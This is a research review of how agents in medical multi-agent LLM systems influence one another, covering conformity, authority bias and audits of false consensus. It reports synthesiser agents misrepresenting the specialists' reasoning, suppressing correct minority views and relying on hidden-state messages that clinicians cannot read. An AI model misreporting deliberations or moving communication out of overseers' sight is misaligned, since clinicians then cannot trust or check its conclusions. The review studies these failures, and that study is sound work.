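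Labels in the prompt also matter. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's own previous response and another agent's response, without changing the text. This shifted *m* by 0.75 to 1.30 towards whichever response was labelled as the agent's own. Moving the response within the prompt shifted *m* by at most about 0.03. In a diagnostic tool, the software adds these labels, so its formatting can affect the outcome.

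In another experiment, the prompt described the other agent as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the description from ordinary to professor increased the agent's influence by 0.08 on Qwen, 0.01 on Llama and 0.79 on Gemma. Changing the record from poor to strong increased it by 0.56, 0.88 and 1.91, respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description at all. Prompts in tools such as MeDxAgent give agents titles but no track records, and the effect of a title alone evidently depends on the model.

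Batra and colleagues also traced the influence inside the models. A language model uses earlier text mainly through attention, a mechanism that lets the computation at each position draw on the positions before it. The researchers blocked all attention to the disagreeing agents' messages. This removed the whole effect of the messages in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% of it in Qwen. Only eight of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The others carry the earlier text forward in a running summary, which this method can't block. An investigator who examined only Qwen's attention would therefore miss about a fifth of the influence. (Blocking a passage of the same length in the agent's own earlier response made the other agents' influence slightly stronger, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the result.)

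### When a message replaces a correct answer

A synthesiser usually reads the case along with the specialists' opinions. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement much like this. A first agent drafts an answer, and a second agent reads the draft together with its own evidence, such as passages that contain the answer, and gives the final answer. The tasks were reading comprehension, questions that require several facts, and database queries, none of them medical.

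The second agent answered correctly from its evidence alone in 2,667 combinations of question and model. When it also received the first agent's message, it got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong. In the worst of 25 pairings of model and benchmark, the share was 32%. These percentages include questions on which the first agent was right, so the risk from a wrong message is higher.

They checked 82 of the harmful changes in detail. In 77 of them (94%), the second agent gave the same wrong answer as the message. If the message had merely distracted the agent, its errors would have been more varied.

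The problem was hard to see in the written reasoning. In a sample of 60 reasoning traces from two of the stronger models, two annotators agreed almost perfectly that the second agent had cited the relevant evidence but then followed the other agent's wrong answer. A synthesiser that behaved like this could correctly cite the clear X-ray and the recent surgery and still diagnose a heart attack because the cardiology agent had.

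Gong and colleagues also reversed the messages' conclusions while keeping their citations and format. In all 11 pairings they tested, making a correct conclusion wrong lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it. When they changed only the final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine pairings, so a conclusion sometimes affects the diagnosis even when the reasons don't support it.

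The second agent made far fewer errors when it got another attempt without a message. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini changed 2 correct answers to wrong ones without the message and 17 with it. Letting the agent answer before reading the message, calling the message "unverified tool output" and removing its source all failed to protect the agent. Batra and colleagues' most effective descriptions gave a track record or marked the text as the agent's own. Gong and colleagues' labels did neither, which may explain why the two studies' results on labels seem to conflict.

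Messages also corrected many wrong answers. When the second agent had its own evidence, the average effect of a message on accuracy was close to zero (−0.6 points, interval −4.1 to 3.3) because the benefits and harms nearly cancelled. Even wrong messages sometimes helped. In one set of questions, wrong drafts by the model Kimi-K2.6 raised accuracy by 19 points on those the second agent could not have answered alone, often because the right answer appeared somewhere in the draft's reasoning. The wrong drafts lowered accuracy by 23 points on questions the second agent could have answered alone, but there were only 18 of these.

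Messages could therefore decide many individual answers even if they change accuracy only slightly on average. Similarly, MeDxAgent's accuracy dropped only slightly when its builders removed the specialist panel, but the panel may still have decided many individual answers.

### The medical experiments

Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, ran similar tests on medical questions with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. They recorded an agent's answer to a licensing-exam question, then showed it messages from two other agents that had chosen the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The agent switched to that option in 15 of 40 cases (38%). When a single other agent asserted an arbitrary wrong answer, the agent switched in none of 20 cases.

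In 100 cases, agents adopted a confidently stated wrong answer 42% of the time and a hedged one 14% of the time. In diagnostic tools that attach a confidence score to each opinion, those scores may influence the other agents' answers as well as inform the clinician.

The researchers' own results suggest that a second agent and the rationale both help persuade the tested agent, although the researchers conclude that only the second agent matters. On harder exam questions, two agents with reasons drawn from the case persuaded the tested agent 85% of the time. Removing one of them lowered this to 73%, as did keeping both but giving them generic reasons. On questions made from chest X-ray reports, however, case-specific reasons added only three points, which could be chance.

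They also showed the model 150 chest X-rays containing a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and asked whether one was present. Alone, the model was right on 143. When two agents presented as senior radiologists gave the wrong reading, it followed them on 92 (61%). An incorrect flag attributed to an automated screening system changed only one reading. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the radiologists' titles from the effect of there being two of them. An earlier audit of medical panels reported that authority can take the place of checking.

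An older clinical simulation is closer to a real consultation but gives weaker evidence. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, used GPT-4.1 for every role. A doctor agent questions a patient agent for ten turns and may then consult a specialist agent for up to five. At a point where the doctor agent's working diagnosis had shifted sharply in an earlier run, another agent inserts a suggestion. It names a specialty and a type of disease, either correct or incorrect, and sometimes adds reasons. (The title refers to human interventions, but a model wrote the suggestions.)

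| Suggestion | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Correct, without reasons | 56% |
| Correct, with reasons | 60% |
| Incorrect, without reasons | 48% |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 48% |

Liu and colleagues describe the system as equally sensitive to good and bad suggestions, but in their table, good suggestions helped more than bad ones hurt. The differences are also tiny. If this comparison used 50 cases, as a companion experiment with the same 50% baseline did, the fall from 50% to 48% is a difference of one patient, and the apparent benefit of adding reasons to a correct suggestion is a difference of two.

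Good suggestions also had an unfair advantage because the agent that wrote them knew the correct diagnosis. For a patient with an epidermoid cyst, it wrote "Dermatology. Subcategory: Cutaneous Cysts", which nearly names the diagnosis.

Bad suggestions did more damage in a subset of 25 cases. When one arrived while the doctor agent was still questioning the patient, accuracy fell from 60% to 32%, whether or not the suggestion came with reasons. The paper's headline gain of up to 40% is less trustworthy because it appears to rest on a baseline of 19.0% for 25 cases, which no whole number of correct diagnoses would give. Four correct out of 21 would give 19.0%, and another experiment in the paper used 21 cases.

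In one of the printed dialogues, the doctor agent politely acknowledged an inserted suggestion but made little use of it. The patient was confused, feverish and stiff, and took haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug. The suggestion, which came with reasons, was viral encephalitis. The doctor agent called this "an important consideration", but pointed to the haloperidol, rigidity and sweating, and kept neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, as a strong possibility. A reader who checked only whether the agents responded to each other would overestimate how much this suggestion mattered.

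### Larger and newer models

Batra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger or closed models. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found similar conformity in teams of ten copies of the same model, with agents adopting the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. But those models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the finding strengthens the evidence of conformity only for small models.

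Other experiments show that messages influence larger models too, but to very different degrees. Hao and colleagues gave models a constructed wrong answer from one other agent, on questions selected because GPT-4o seemed susceptible on them. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time, and 87% of the time when it came with plausible but mistaken reasons specific to the question. The figures were 23% and 54% for Qwen3-Plus, and 20% and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The increases in all three models fit Batra and colleagues' finding that a message's reasoning has influence.

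*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that conformity rose with each additional agent asserting a wrong answer. It also reports that an answer was more persuasive to the models when it came with reasons and less persuasive when it was stated with confidence. The finding on confidence conflicts with the result for Gemini on medical questions, so a designer can't assume that confident wording has the same effect in every model.

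Newer models can be hard to persuade on questions without a correct answer. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.4 and several others kept their moral positions when two of three other agents opposed them, and some yielded only when all three did. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had models from the GPT-5.6 family and two other model families debate political and social questions. Their final choice matched their first in more than 90% of comparisons. The share of replies reporting strong agreement, however, was 71% to 96% when the prompt asked for a friendly tone and 10% to 19% when it asked for a hostile one. The tone of a discussion is therefore a poor sign of whether the agents have changed position.

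So we can reasonably expect messages to have some influence in a diagnostic tool built on a large model, but only tests on that tool can show how much. It is less certain that agents built on such models often decide before writing their replies. Larger models tend to depend less on written reasoning when they answer alone, which makes such me-too replies plausible, but the forced-answer test still needs to be run on them.

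### Messages that aren't text

Some recent systems use latent communication, in which agents exchange hidden states (a model's internal numbers) instead of text. This can save computing time and preserve information that would be lost in text. But a clinician can't read such a message, and an investigator can't search it for a laboratory value, delete one finding from it or compare it with the final summary.

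It is still possible to test whether the message has an effect. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compared a receiving model's accuracy with no message, with the real message, and with a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. On school mathematics problems, the real message lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 1.00 point, which looks like almost no effect. That figure is the sum of two larger ones:

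−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, so merely receiving a message did harm. Accuracy was 5.17 points higher with the real message than with the wrong one, so the real message's content helped.

On harder mathematics, the real message raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points, but a message about a different problem raised it by 8.33 points. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on the message being about the right problem. The samples are small (100 and 60 problems), and the pattern on school mathematics reversed in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model.

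The equivalent test in a text-based diagnostic tool would replace the respiratory agent's opinion with one about another patient. Anyone reading the transcript would notice the swap, but if the agents exchanged hidden states, only the experimenter would know. The test can also show that the content of a hidden message matters without showing which finding in it affected the diagnosis.

Batra and colleagues replaced the sending agent's written response with its internal state at the moment it answered. The internal state reproduced at most about 11% of the written response's effect, and it moved the receiving model towards the sender's answer even when that answer was wrong. They transferred only a small part of the sender's computation, so systems designed for latent communication may pass on much more.

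### How many opinions is a panel worth?

If agents change their answers to match each other, three matching opinions provide less evidence than three independent ones. A standard formula from survey statistics can be used to calculate how much less. If each agent scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and its chance of being right is *p*, the variance of one score is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the average of three independent scores is a third of that.

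Now suppose that the agents tend to be right and wrong together, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two. The variance of their average becomes:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + 2*ρ*) ÷ 3

The number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance is:

*n* = 3 ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the general version, *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) for *K* agents. Three agents count as three with no correlation, 1.5 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.07 with a correlation of 0.9.

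Batra and colleagues ran 600 of their questions for twelve rounds and applied the formula to the questions on which the three agents initially disagreed. By the end, three agents that had read each other's messages were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reflected alone. Between 94% and 99% of the groups that exchanged messages were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents reflected alone.

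The agents made most changes to their answers early. With Qwen, 90% of the discussing groups made no changes after the first round of messages, yet the agents' responses kept getting longer. A clinician who read the whole transcript would mostly be reading text the agents wrote after their answers had stopped changing.

Three agents that all adopt a colleague's correct diagnosis are perfectly correlated, so a value near 1 doesn't mean that the panel is wrong. In the main three-round experiment, discussion improved on a simple majority vote of the first answers by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.5 for Llama, which could be chance. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote of GPT-4o copies was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies exchanged full reasoning or reconsidered alone.

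But unanimous errors became more common. With Qwen, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer for 9.8% of questions after discussion, compared with 6.6% after reflection. With Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%, and with Gemma the increase was 3.6 points. When a 2–1 split ended in unanimity, the agents agreed on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. This tendency helps the breathless woman, because two of the three agents initially diagnose an embolism. If two had initially diagnosed a heart attack, all three would probably have agreed on that wrong diagnosis.

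Using different models may preserve more independence but doesn't guarantee it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that were judging general language tasks. Because the models shared errors, the panel was worth about two independent votes, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best single member on any of the datasets.

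## What does agreement among specialist agents show?

Specialist agents can agree because they all make the same mistake. In one run of the MedAgents system, a baby who was well at birth developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting baby foods. Agents playing a paediatrician, a geneticist and a neonatologist all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar in milk, because they assumed that baby foods had introduced lactose. The synthesiser wrote that all three agreed. But milk also contains lactose, and the baby had tolerated feeding since birth. The timing pointed to hereditary fructose intolerance, the correct answer.

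The synthesiser reported the agreement correctly. But all the agents ran on Qwen-3, a small model, and their three opinions shared one false premise. When errors are correlated like this, three matching opinions can provide little more evidence than one. The written reasons should help a reader notice this, because she can check whether each opinion adds a finding, repeats one or contradicts another.

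### An audit of 14,400 runs

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called MedAgentAudit to look for such problems in six medical multi-agent systems. The baby's case is one of its examples. The revised 2026 version covers MedAgents, MDAgents, ColaCare, MAC, HealthcareAgent and ReConcile. ColaCare, like MedAgents, has its specialists review a synthesiser's draft until they agree or run out of rounds. ReConcile has no synthesiser and takes a vote weighted by the agents' confidence.

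The questions came from six datasets. Three contain only text: MedQA (licensing-exam questions), MedXpertQA (harder exam questions) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts). The other three pair each question with a medical image: PathVQA (pathology), VQA-RAD (radiology) and SLAKE (radiology). The researchers took 100 questions from each dataset and ran every system on them with four different models, for a total of 14,400 runs on 600 distinct questions. Within a run, all agents used the same model.

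To build a list of failure types, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read 720 transcripts and label the problems it found. Two clinical experts condensed the labels into ten types. Two experts then annotated 360 more transcripts and found no new types. The kappa for agreement between these two annotators was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, audited the 14,400 runs. At fixed steps, it checked the transcript so far for a given failure, without altering the run. Clinicians then reviewed 400 of its decisions (20 flags and 20 non-flags per failure type), with three clinicians judging each one. By majority vote, they overturned 48 of the 200 flags and 6 of the 200 non-flags. The auditor's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed failures into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.845.

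| Stage | Failure | Share of audited runs | Flags the clinicians upheld, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Observation that the case doesn't support | 16.63% | 13 |
| | Image or question ignored | 4.59% | 17 |
| Discussion | Specialty doesn't fit the case | 22.71% | 19 |
| | No specialist reasoning | 42.73% | 12 |
| | Initial views repeated | 98.42% | 17 |
| | Conflict left unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
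| Synthesis | Authority bias (a role or style of writing counts for more than the evidence) | 28.76% | 13 |
| | Answer reversed between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 |
| | Contradictory reasons neglected | 5.48% | 17 |
| | Correct minority view suppressed | 5.11% | 14 |

A run counts towards a failure type if the auditor flagged that failure at any step, so systems with more steps have more chances to fail. The rates also have different denominators. The audit leaves out the cases that MDAgents sent to a single agent, about 80% of its total, and the rate for reversed answers covers only runs in which the researchers could compare one round with another.

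The last column is a reason to treat the percentages as approximate. The clinicians rejected 7 of the 20 unsupported-observation flags, which suggests that 16.63% is too high. But they found 2 real failures among the 20 steps the auditor had passed, and since it passed far more steps than it flagged, even a small miss rate could mean many missed failures. The clinicians agreed with one another least about the failures in synthesis, with a kappa between 0.41 and 0.50 for authority bias, suppressed minorities and neglected contradictions.

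The systems' consensus was also no more accurate overall than one model answering alone. Of the 144 combinations of system, model and dataset, the multi-agent system did better in 57, the same in 17 and worse in 70. GPT-5.2 answered 77% of PubMedQA questions correctly on its own and 67% to 72% within the six systems. But on VQA-RAD, all six systems improved on Gemini-3-Flash's 69%. With only 100 questions per comparison, many of the small differences could be due to chance.

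### From a misread image to a repeated opinion

Most unsupported observations concerned images. The auditor flagged them in 23% to 36% of runs on the three image datasets and in 3% to 8% of runs on text. The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 1.11% on text, while the small image model Qwen-3VL reached 58.05% on images. Gemini-3-Flash had the lowest rate on images, 8.35%, but it was also the auditor. If it misread an image the same way in both roles, it would not have flagged the error.

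In one PathVQA run, the question was whether a photograph showed part of the temporal bone, at the side of the skull. One agent chose the right answer but mistook the white specimen label for a "surgical clamp", and so described the photograph as an operation. No other agent corrected this, and all the agents eventually agreed on the wrong answer. A clinician who checked only that agent's initial answer would have missed the mistake.

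Some panels lacked the expertise their labels implied. For a microscope slide of the cervix, MedAgents recruited radiology, internal medicine and surgery agents, but no pathologist. The auditor flagged this kind of mismatch in 79% of PathVQA assignments. In another run, an internal medicine agent had to decide whether a tumour was bloody, and its whole rationale was that the specimen looked "reddish" and "moist".

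The 42.73% figure for missing specialist reasoning partly reflects systems that were never designed to provide a cardiologist's or neurologist's view. MAC and ReConcile don't assign specialties. HealthcareAgent, which had the highest rate (91.44%), starts with a general doctor and adds reviewers for ethics, emergencies and medical errors. Where a system did assign specialties but its agents gave only generic comments, agreement between "cardiology" and "neurology" is closer to one generalist answering twice than to two specialists agreeing.

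Repetition was nearly universal. The auditor flagged it when an agent's later message added no new finding, correction or argument. In one example, the agents had to decide from an abstract whether an ultrasound scan before puncture makes it easier to insert a line into the jugular vein. The study found no difference in 188 patients and a benefit in the other 52, so the correct answer was "maybe". All three agents answered "yes" because of the 52. The radiology agent's review then repeated the point about the 52, added a general remark about guidelines, and never mentioned the 188.

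However, an agent that repeats a correct and complete opinion has made no error. If the X-ray is clear, the oxygen is low and the patient has just had surgery, a reviewer may have nothing to add. The auditor marked 91% of first-round reviews on MedQA as repetition, and the three larger models got 90% to 95% of those questions right in all six systems. It marked slightly fewer, 87%, on MedXpertQA, where accuracy ranged from 13% to 73%. Repetition is therefore a poor sign that a diagnosis is wrong. But the second message is still weak confirmation of the first, so Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians, "Do not treat repeated agreement as a second opinion."

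Some of the review was useful. In a question about inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, an agent first answered that the setting did not impair the procedure, because success rates were not significantly different. On review, it noted that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the oesophagus, and that speed mattered as well as placement, and it changed to the correct answer. Its first opinion had also read plausibly, although it did not address the weakness in the evidence.

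### When the summary misreports the deliberation

Some of the audited runs raise doubts about whether the final report accurately reflects how the agents reached their answer. In the second round of one MedAgents run on a pelvic CT scan, two specialists still chose answer A, but the synthesiser followed the agent labelled Radiology and answered B. An accurate report would have to state that two specialists chose A and that the synthesiser preferred the third specialist's answer because of its role. A clinician who received only "B" with a radiological justification would not learn about the disagreement or how it was settled.

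In these runs, one model played all the specialists, so the specialist labels added no skill. People defer to a hospital radiologist about a scan because she has trained to read scans, and that reason doesn't hold for these agents. The same doubt applies to MeDxAgent's rule that the relevant specialist should outweigh the rest.

Following the majority is no safer. In a VQA-RAD run, the radiology agent correctly reported that the brain's ventricles (its fluid-filled spaces) were enlarged, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The synthesiser did at least record the disagreement and acknowledge that imaging expertise was relevant, but it chose "normal" because two of the three agents had. In both runs, the synthesiser settled a disagreement about an image based on which agents had given which answer, without checking the image again.

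The lymph-node case is a clearer failure of report fidelity, because the summary misrepresented the specialists' reasoning. The question asked which group of lymph nodes counts as distant, rather than regional, in cancer of the oesophagus. All three specialists chose option E, when the correct answer was G, but they relied on incompatible staging rules. The internal medicine agent wrote that stations 1 to 20 are regional, yet treated station 1 as non-regional under some schemes. The radiology agent placed station 1 outside the main regional groups. The surgery agent classed station 20 as non-regional as well. The synthesiser reported that the three agreed and described their differences as variations in terminology.

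A doctor who read that summary would conclude that three specialists had applied the same staging rule. To find out that they hadn't, she would have to compare their rationales line by line, which the summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

Answers sometimes changed without explanation. In a ColaCare run, the agents considered whether cancer surgery has a "July effect", meaning worse results when new trainees start. After adjustment, the study showed no increase in deaths or overall complications, only in blood-related ones. The synthesiser treated that as a "yes" in the first round and a "maybe" in the second, with no new evidence. The correct answer was "no". A report written after the second round could present "maybe" as settled, and the reader would not know that the same finding had just supported "yes".

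The 5.11% figure for suppressed minorities probably understates how often this failure occurs when it matters, because the denominator includes runs in which all the agents agreed and there was no minority to suppress. The rate must be higher among runs in which one agent was right and the others wrong, but we can't tell how much higher from the overall figure.

Zhu and colleagues also report that authority bias strengthens over successive rounds. The auditor flagged it in 35.30% of the 4,802 first-round syntheses, 63.23% of the 310 second-round ones and 68.75% of the 96 third-round ones. But the rounds cover different sets of cases, because MedAgents and ColaCare stop as soon as the reviewers agree. The later rounds consist of cases in which the agents disagreed, and those give a synthesiser more opportunity to favour one role over another. The same limitation applies to the rise in neglected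 contradictions, from 3.39% to 69.79%. To find out whether extra rounds make either problem more common, the researchers would have to compare the same cases at each round or assign the number of rounds at random.

### What a flag can't establish

The auditor only read what the agents wrote. Nobody changed a message and reran a system to see whether the diagnosis changed, so a flag can identify a problem in the text but can't show what caused the diagnosis.

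In the pelvic CT case, the synthesiser may have answered B because of the word "Radiology", or it may have read the scan as B independently and then cited the radiology agent as support. The transcript would look the same either way. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by swapping the specialty labels on the opinions. Labels mattered in Batra and colleagues' non-medical debates, so the first explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it for this scan.

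The flag can also miss cases in which a role label swayed the synthesiser but the synthesiser wrote only about the image. The 28.76% therefore estimates how often the written synthesis relies on authority, and the share of diagnoses that authority decided could be higher or lower.

The same applies to the misread specimen label. The phrase "surgical clamp" probably misled the later agents, since they adopted the false description and then changed a correct answer, but only a rerun without that phrase could confirm this. An audit of this kind is a good way to choose which messages to test, because repeating every run with every message altered is impractical.

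### Comparing the reasons behind one answer

Wang and Yang (2026) studied agreement more directly in *The Consistency Illusion*. In their example, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give different explanations of how it works. One says that it stimulates the heart's beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Only the second explanation is right, and a drug that worked in the third way would tend to slow the heart further. A majority vote records three votes for atropine and discards the explanations.

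Their score, called CARA, compares the rationales of agents that gave the majority answer. Software splits each rationale into steps and compares every step from one agent with every step from another. A separate language model estimates the probability that the two steps contradict each other. If it exceeds 0.7, the pair of steps scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the similarity of their meanings, as measured by a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Each step then keeps its best match:

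pair score = ½ × (average best match for agent A's steps + average best match for agent B's steps)

Wang and Yang average this over all pairs of agreeing agents, then add 1 and halve the result so that it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the respiratory agent writes "Low oxygen with a clear X-ray suggests a clot" and "Pneumonia is unlikely", and the haematology agent writes "Surgery three weeks ago raises the risk of a clot" and "The low oxygen fits a clot". If the best-match scores are 0.9 and 0.5 for the first agent's sentences and 0.6 and 0.9 for the second's, they average to a pair score of 0.725, or about 0.86 after rescaling.

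As written, the formula keeps only the best match for each step, so a step scores −1 only if it contradicts every step in the other rationale. In the atropine example, each rationale might also include "atropine is the first choice for a slow heartbeat". The false claim about beta-1 receptors could match that sentence quite well, and the contradiction would then not affect the score.

The experiment used three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model. They answered 500 MedQA questions and 499 from MedThink-Bench, a set of medical questions for which experts have written out the key points of reasoning. Each agent first answered alone, then saw the other two replies and answered again.

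| | MedQA, before debate | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before debate | MedThink-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Similarity of reasoning | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| Combined score | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.881 |
| Questions with no majority answer | 0.4% | 15.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

After debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was also less alike. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. Accuracy hardly changed. On MedQA, the combined score was not distinguishably lower than that of agents that voted without debate. On MedThink-Bench, it was slightly lower with Qwen (by 0.30 standard deviations) and much lower with Llama 3.3 70B (by 1.32), though the Llama test had only 100 questions.

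The prompts may offer a simpler explanation for part of this. In the first round, the user's message ended by asking the agents to think step by step. In the second, it ended by asking only for an answer in a set format, though the earlier request still appeared further up. Agents that write shorter rationales have fewer chances to contradict each other and fewer steps that can match. On a subset of 100 MedThink-Bench questions, 5% of the agents that gave the majority answer after debate had written no reasoning steps.

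After debate, the agents' reasoning also covered fewer of the experts' key points, 80.2% compared with 88.8% without debate. Shorter replies could explain this too. Whatever the cause, a tool that displayed only the final round would show a clinician a less complete account than the agents had already written.

### Excluded questions and weak agreement with people

CARA requires at least two agents to give the same answer, so Wang and Yang had to exclude 15.2% of MedQA questions and 14.2% of MedThink-Bench questions from the post-debate results. The excluded questions were probably harder than average. Hard questions tend to produce more contradictions, so leaving them out could understate how often agents contradicted each other after debate.

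They tested this by filling in values for the missing questions. With moderate values, the contradiction rate was still lower after debate than with independent voting. With the worst possible value, a contradiction in every matched step, the rate was higher after debate, at 18.2% versus 10.8% on MedQA and 18.8% versus 16.1% on MedThink-Bench. No real question came close to that worst case, so contradictions probably still fall after debate, but the data don't guarantee it.

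The researchers describe the fall in the combined score as robust because it survives the same test, but that test could not have overturned it. They filled in the missing scores with a worst-case value of 0.50, which is well below any observed score and could only lower debate's average further. A harder test would fill in high scores. If every missing question scored a perfect 1, debate would come out slightly ahead of independent voting on MedQA, at 0.908 against 0.895. Perfect alignment on the hardest questions is far-fetched, but so is the researchers' assumption of a contradiction in every step.

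The number of excluded questions is puzzlingly high. Discussion made almost every group unanimous in Batra and colleagues' debates, but in Wang and Yang's it apparently left three agents with three different answers on 76 of 500 MedQA questions. Wang and Yang also report 84.2% accuracy after debate on all 500. If the 76 counted as wrong, the agents would have been right on 421 of the remaining 424, which is hard to believe. Perhaps Wang and Yang broke ties when calculating accuracy, or some questions were excluded for another reason, such as replies in an unexpected format.

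Three medically trained people also rated 50 pairs of rationales for how well the reasoning aligned. Their ratings agreed closely with each other (correlations of 0.93 to 0.99) but only weakly with CARA (0.26). Wang and Yang reasonably attribute the weak correlation partly to the narrow range of scores in the sample, since even the lowest-scoring third had an average rating of 4 out of 5, "substantially aligned". But the drop they found on MedThink-Bench, from 0.896 to 0.881, also lies within that narrow range, so a clinician would probably not notice it.

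### Are different reasons a fault?

Wang and Yang also examined the 50 correctly answered questions with the lowest alignment after debate. On MedQA, they attributed the low alignment to "complementary reasoning" (different but compatible lines of argument) in 23 cases and to contradictory premises in only 2. On MedThink-Bench, the numbers were 18 and 1. They class complementary reasoning as a severe failure and contradictory premises as a moderate one.

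That ranking seems backwards for medicine. The respiratory agent cites low oxygen with a clear X-ray, and the haematology agent cites recent surgery. These reasons differ, but both can be true, and together they support embolism better than either does alone. A tool uses several specialties to notice different things. The two invented rationales scored 0.86, below the average for ordinary debate. The quickest way to raise that score would be for both agents to cite the oxygen, but Zhu and colleagues' auditor would then flag the second agent for repetition.

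A little arithmetic shows what the second reason is worth. Suppose embolism and heart attack start out equally likely, the oxygen and X-ray findings are four times as likely with an embolism, and recent surgery is three times as likely. If the findings are independent given the diagnosis, the odds multiply:

1 × 4 × 3 = 12 to 1 in favour of embolism

If both agents cite the oxygen, the odds stay at 4 to 1, no matter how often they repeat it. The surgery adds evidence only because it is a separate fact about the patient.

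However, both facts were already in the record that every agent read, so the agents' opinions aren't independent even though the evidence they point to is. If the synthesiser has already taken account of the surgery, it also shouldn't count the surgery again just because an agent mentions it.

The rationales may also be unfaithful. If the nurse's "query PE" swayed all three agents towards embolism, each might still write a different reason, and one note in the record would look like three separate pieces of evidence. So different written reasons can't establish that the agents reached their answers independently.

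Agreement is worth less when the agents' reasons contradict each other. At most one of the three mechanisms the agents gave for atropine can be right, so at least two agents reached a correct answer with a false explanation. That would matter if the next question depended on the mechanism. Differences in wording are not a fault, and they probably explain much of the low overlap between the concepts that Bolla and colleagues' models cited.

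Wang and Yang also propose a stricter debate format that makes agents' reasoning more similar. This is an improvement if the agents end up sharing correct facts, but not if they merely stop mentioning different ones.

### Can discussion add evidence?

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that agents who only rework one another's text can't gain any evidence, however long they talk. The argument uses mutual information, written *I*(*E*; *O*), which measures in bits how much a text *O* reduces uncertainty about the evidence *E*. Let *E* be the patient's record, *O*₀ the agents' first opinions and *O*₁ their opinions after discussion. If the agents write *O*₁ from *O*₀ alone, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

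*I*(*E*; *O*₁) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*₀)

Whether the breathless woman has had recent surgery is a yes-or-no fact, and learning it provides one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand. The later agents can learn it only if one of the first opinions mentions or hints at her knee replacement. Otherwise, they can only guess. Each further round can lose information about the record but can't restore any. If the agents pass on only a vote among three diagnoses, the vote can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, no matter how detailed the record was.

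The inequality is sound, but it limits evidence rather than accuracy. A later agent can still interpret the same facts better. For example, if the first opinions mention the raised troponin, another agent can add from its training that a clot may cause this, which could correct the diagnosis without any new facts about the patient. Shin also claims that information about the evidence must fall whenever a round merges or summarises the opinions, but a summary that drops only pleasantries or duplicates loses nothing about the patient.

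The argument also holds only if the agents see the evidence just once, at the start. Shin states this condition and excludes debates whose prompts repeat the evidence in each round. Many medical systems do repeat it. In Wang and Yang's debate, the second-round prompt included the original question with all the case details. *O*₁ then depends on *E* as well as *O*₀, so the inequality no longer holds, and Shin's theorem can't explain why their agents' reasoning became less similar. In the discussion of the breathless woman, each agent also receives the case along with the other opinions, so the haematology agent could reread it and find the surgery that everyone had missed.

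The premise does hold for parts of some tools. MeDxAgent's specialists, for instance, work from a summarising agent's note. If the note leaves out the knee replacement, agents who see only that note cannot recover this fact through discussion. Similarly, an agent that receives another agent's description of a scan, but not the scan itself, cannot recover details the description omits.

Shin's experiments are suggestive, but they concern fact-checking, not diagnosis. GPT-4o judged 300 scientific claims against research abstracts under 16 procedures. Shin measured the share of statements in the model's reasoning that the abstract supported, weighted by similarity. Shin calls this faithfulness, but the score measures only support from the evidence, and Shin acknowledges that it isn't a direct estimate of mutual information.

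A single model had a support score of 0.349. One form of debate kept 88% of the single model's accuracy, but its support score fell by 43%. Debate by majority vote scored 0.006, but its output was a verdict of about 30 characters, so there was almost no reasoning to score. The most relevant comparison is between two procedures based on questioning: one that didn't return to the evidence scored 0.308, and one that consulted it at each step scored 0.343. Returning to the evidence helped, but only enough to bring the score to about the level of a single model that had read it once.

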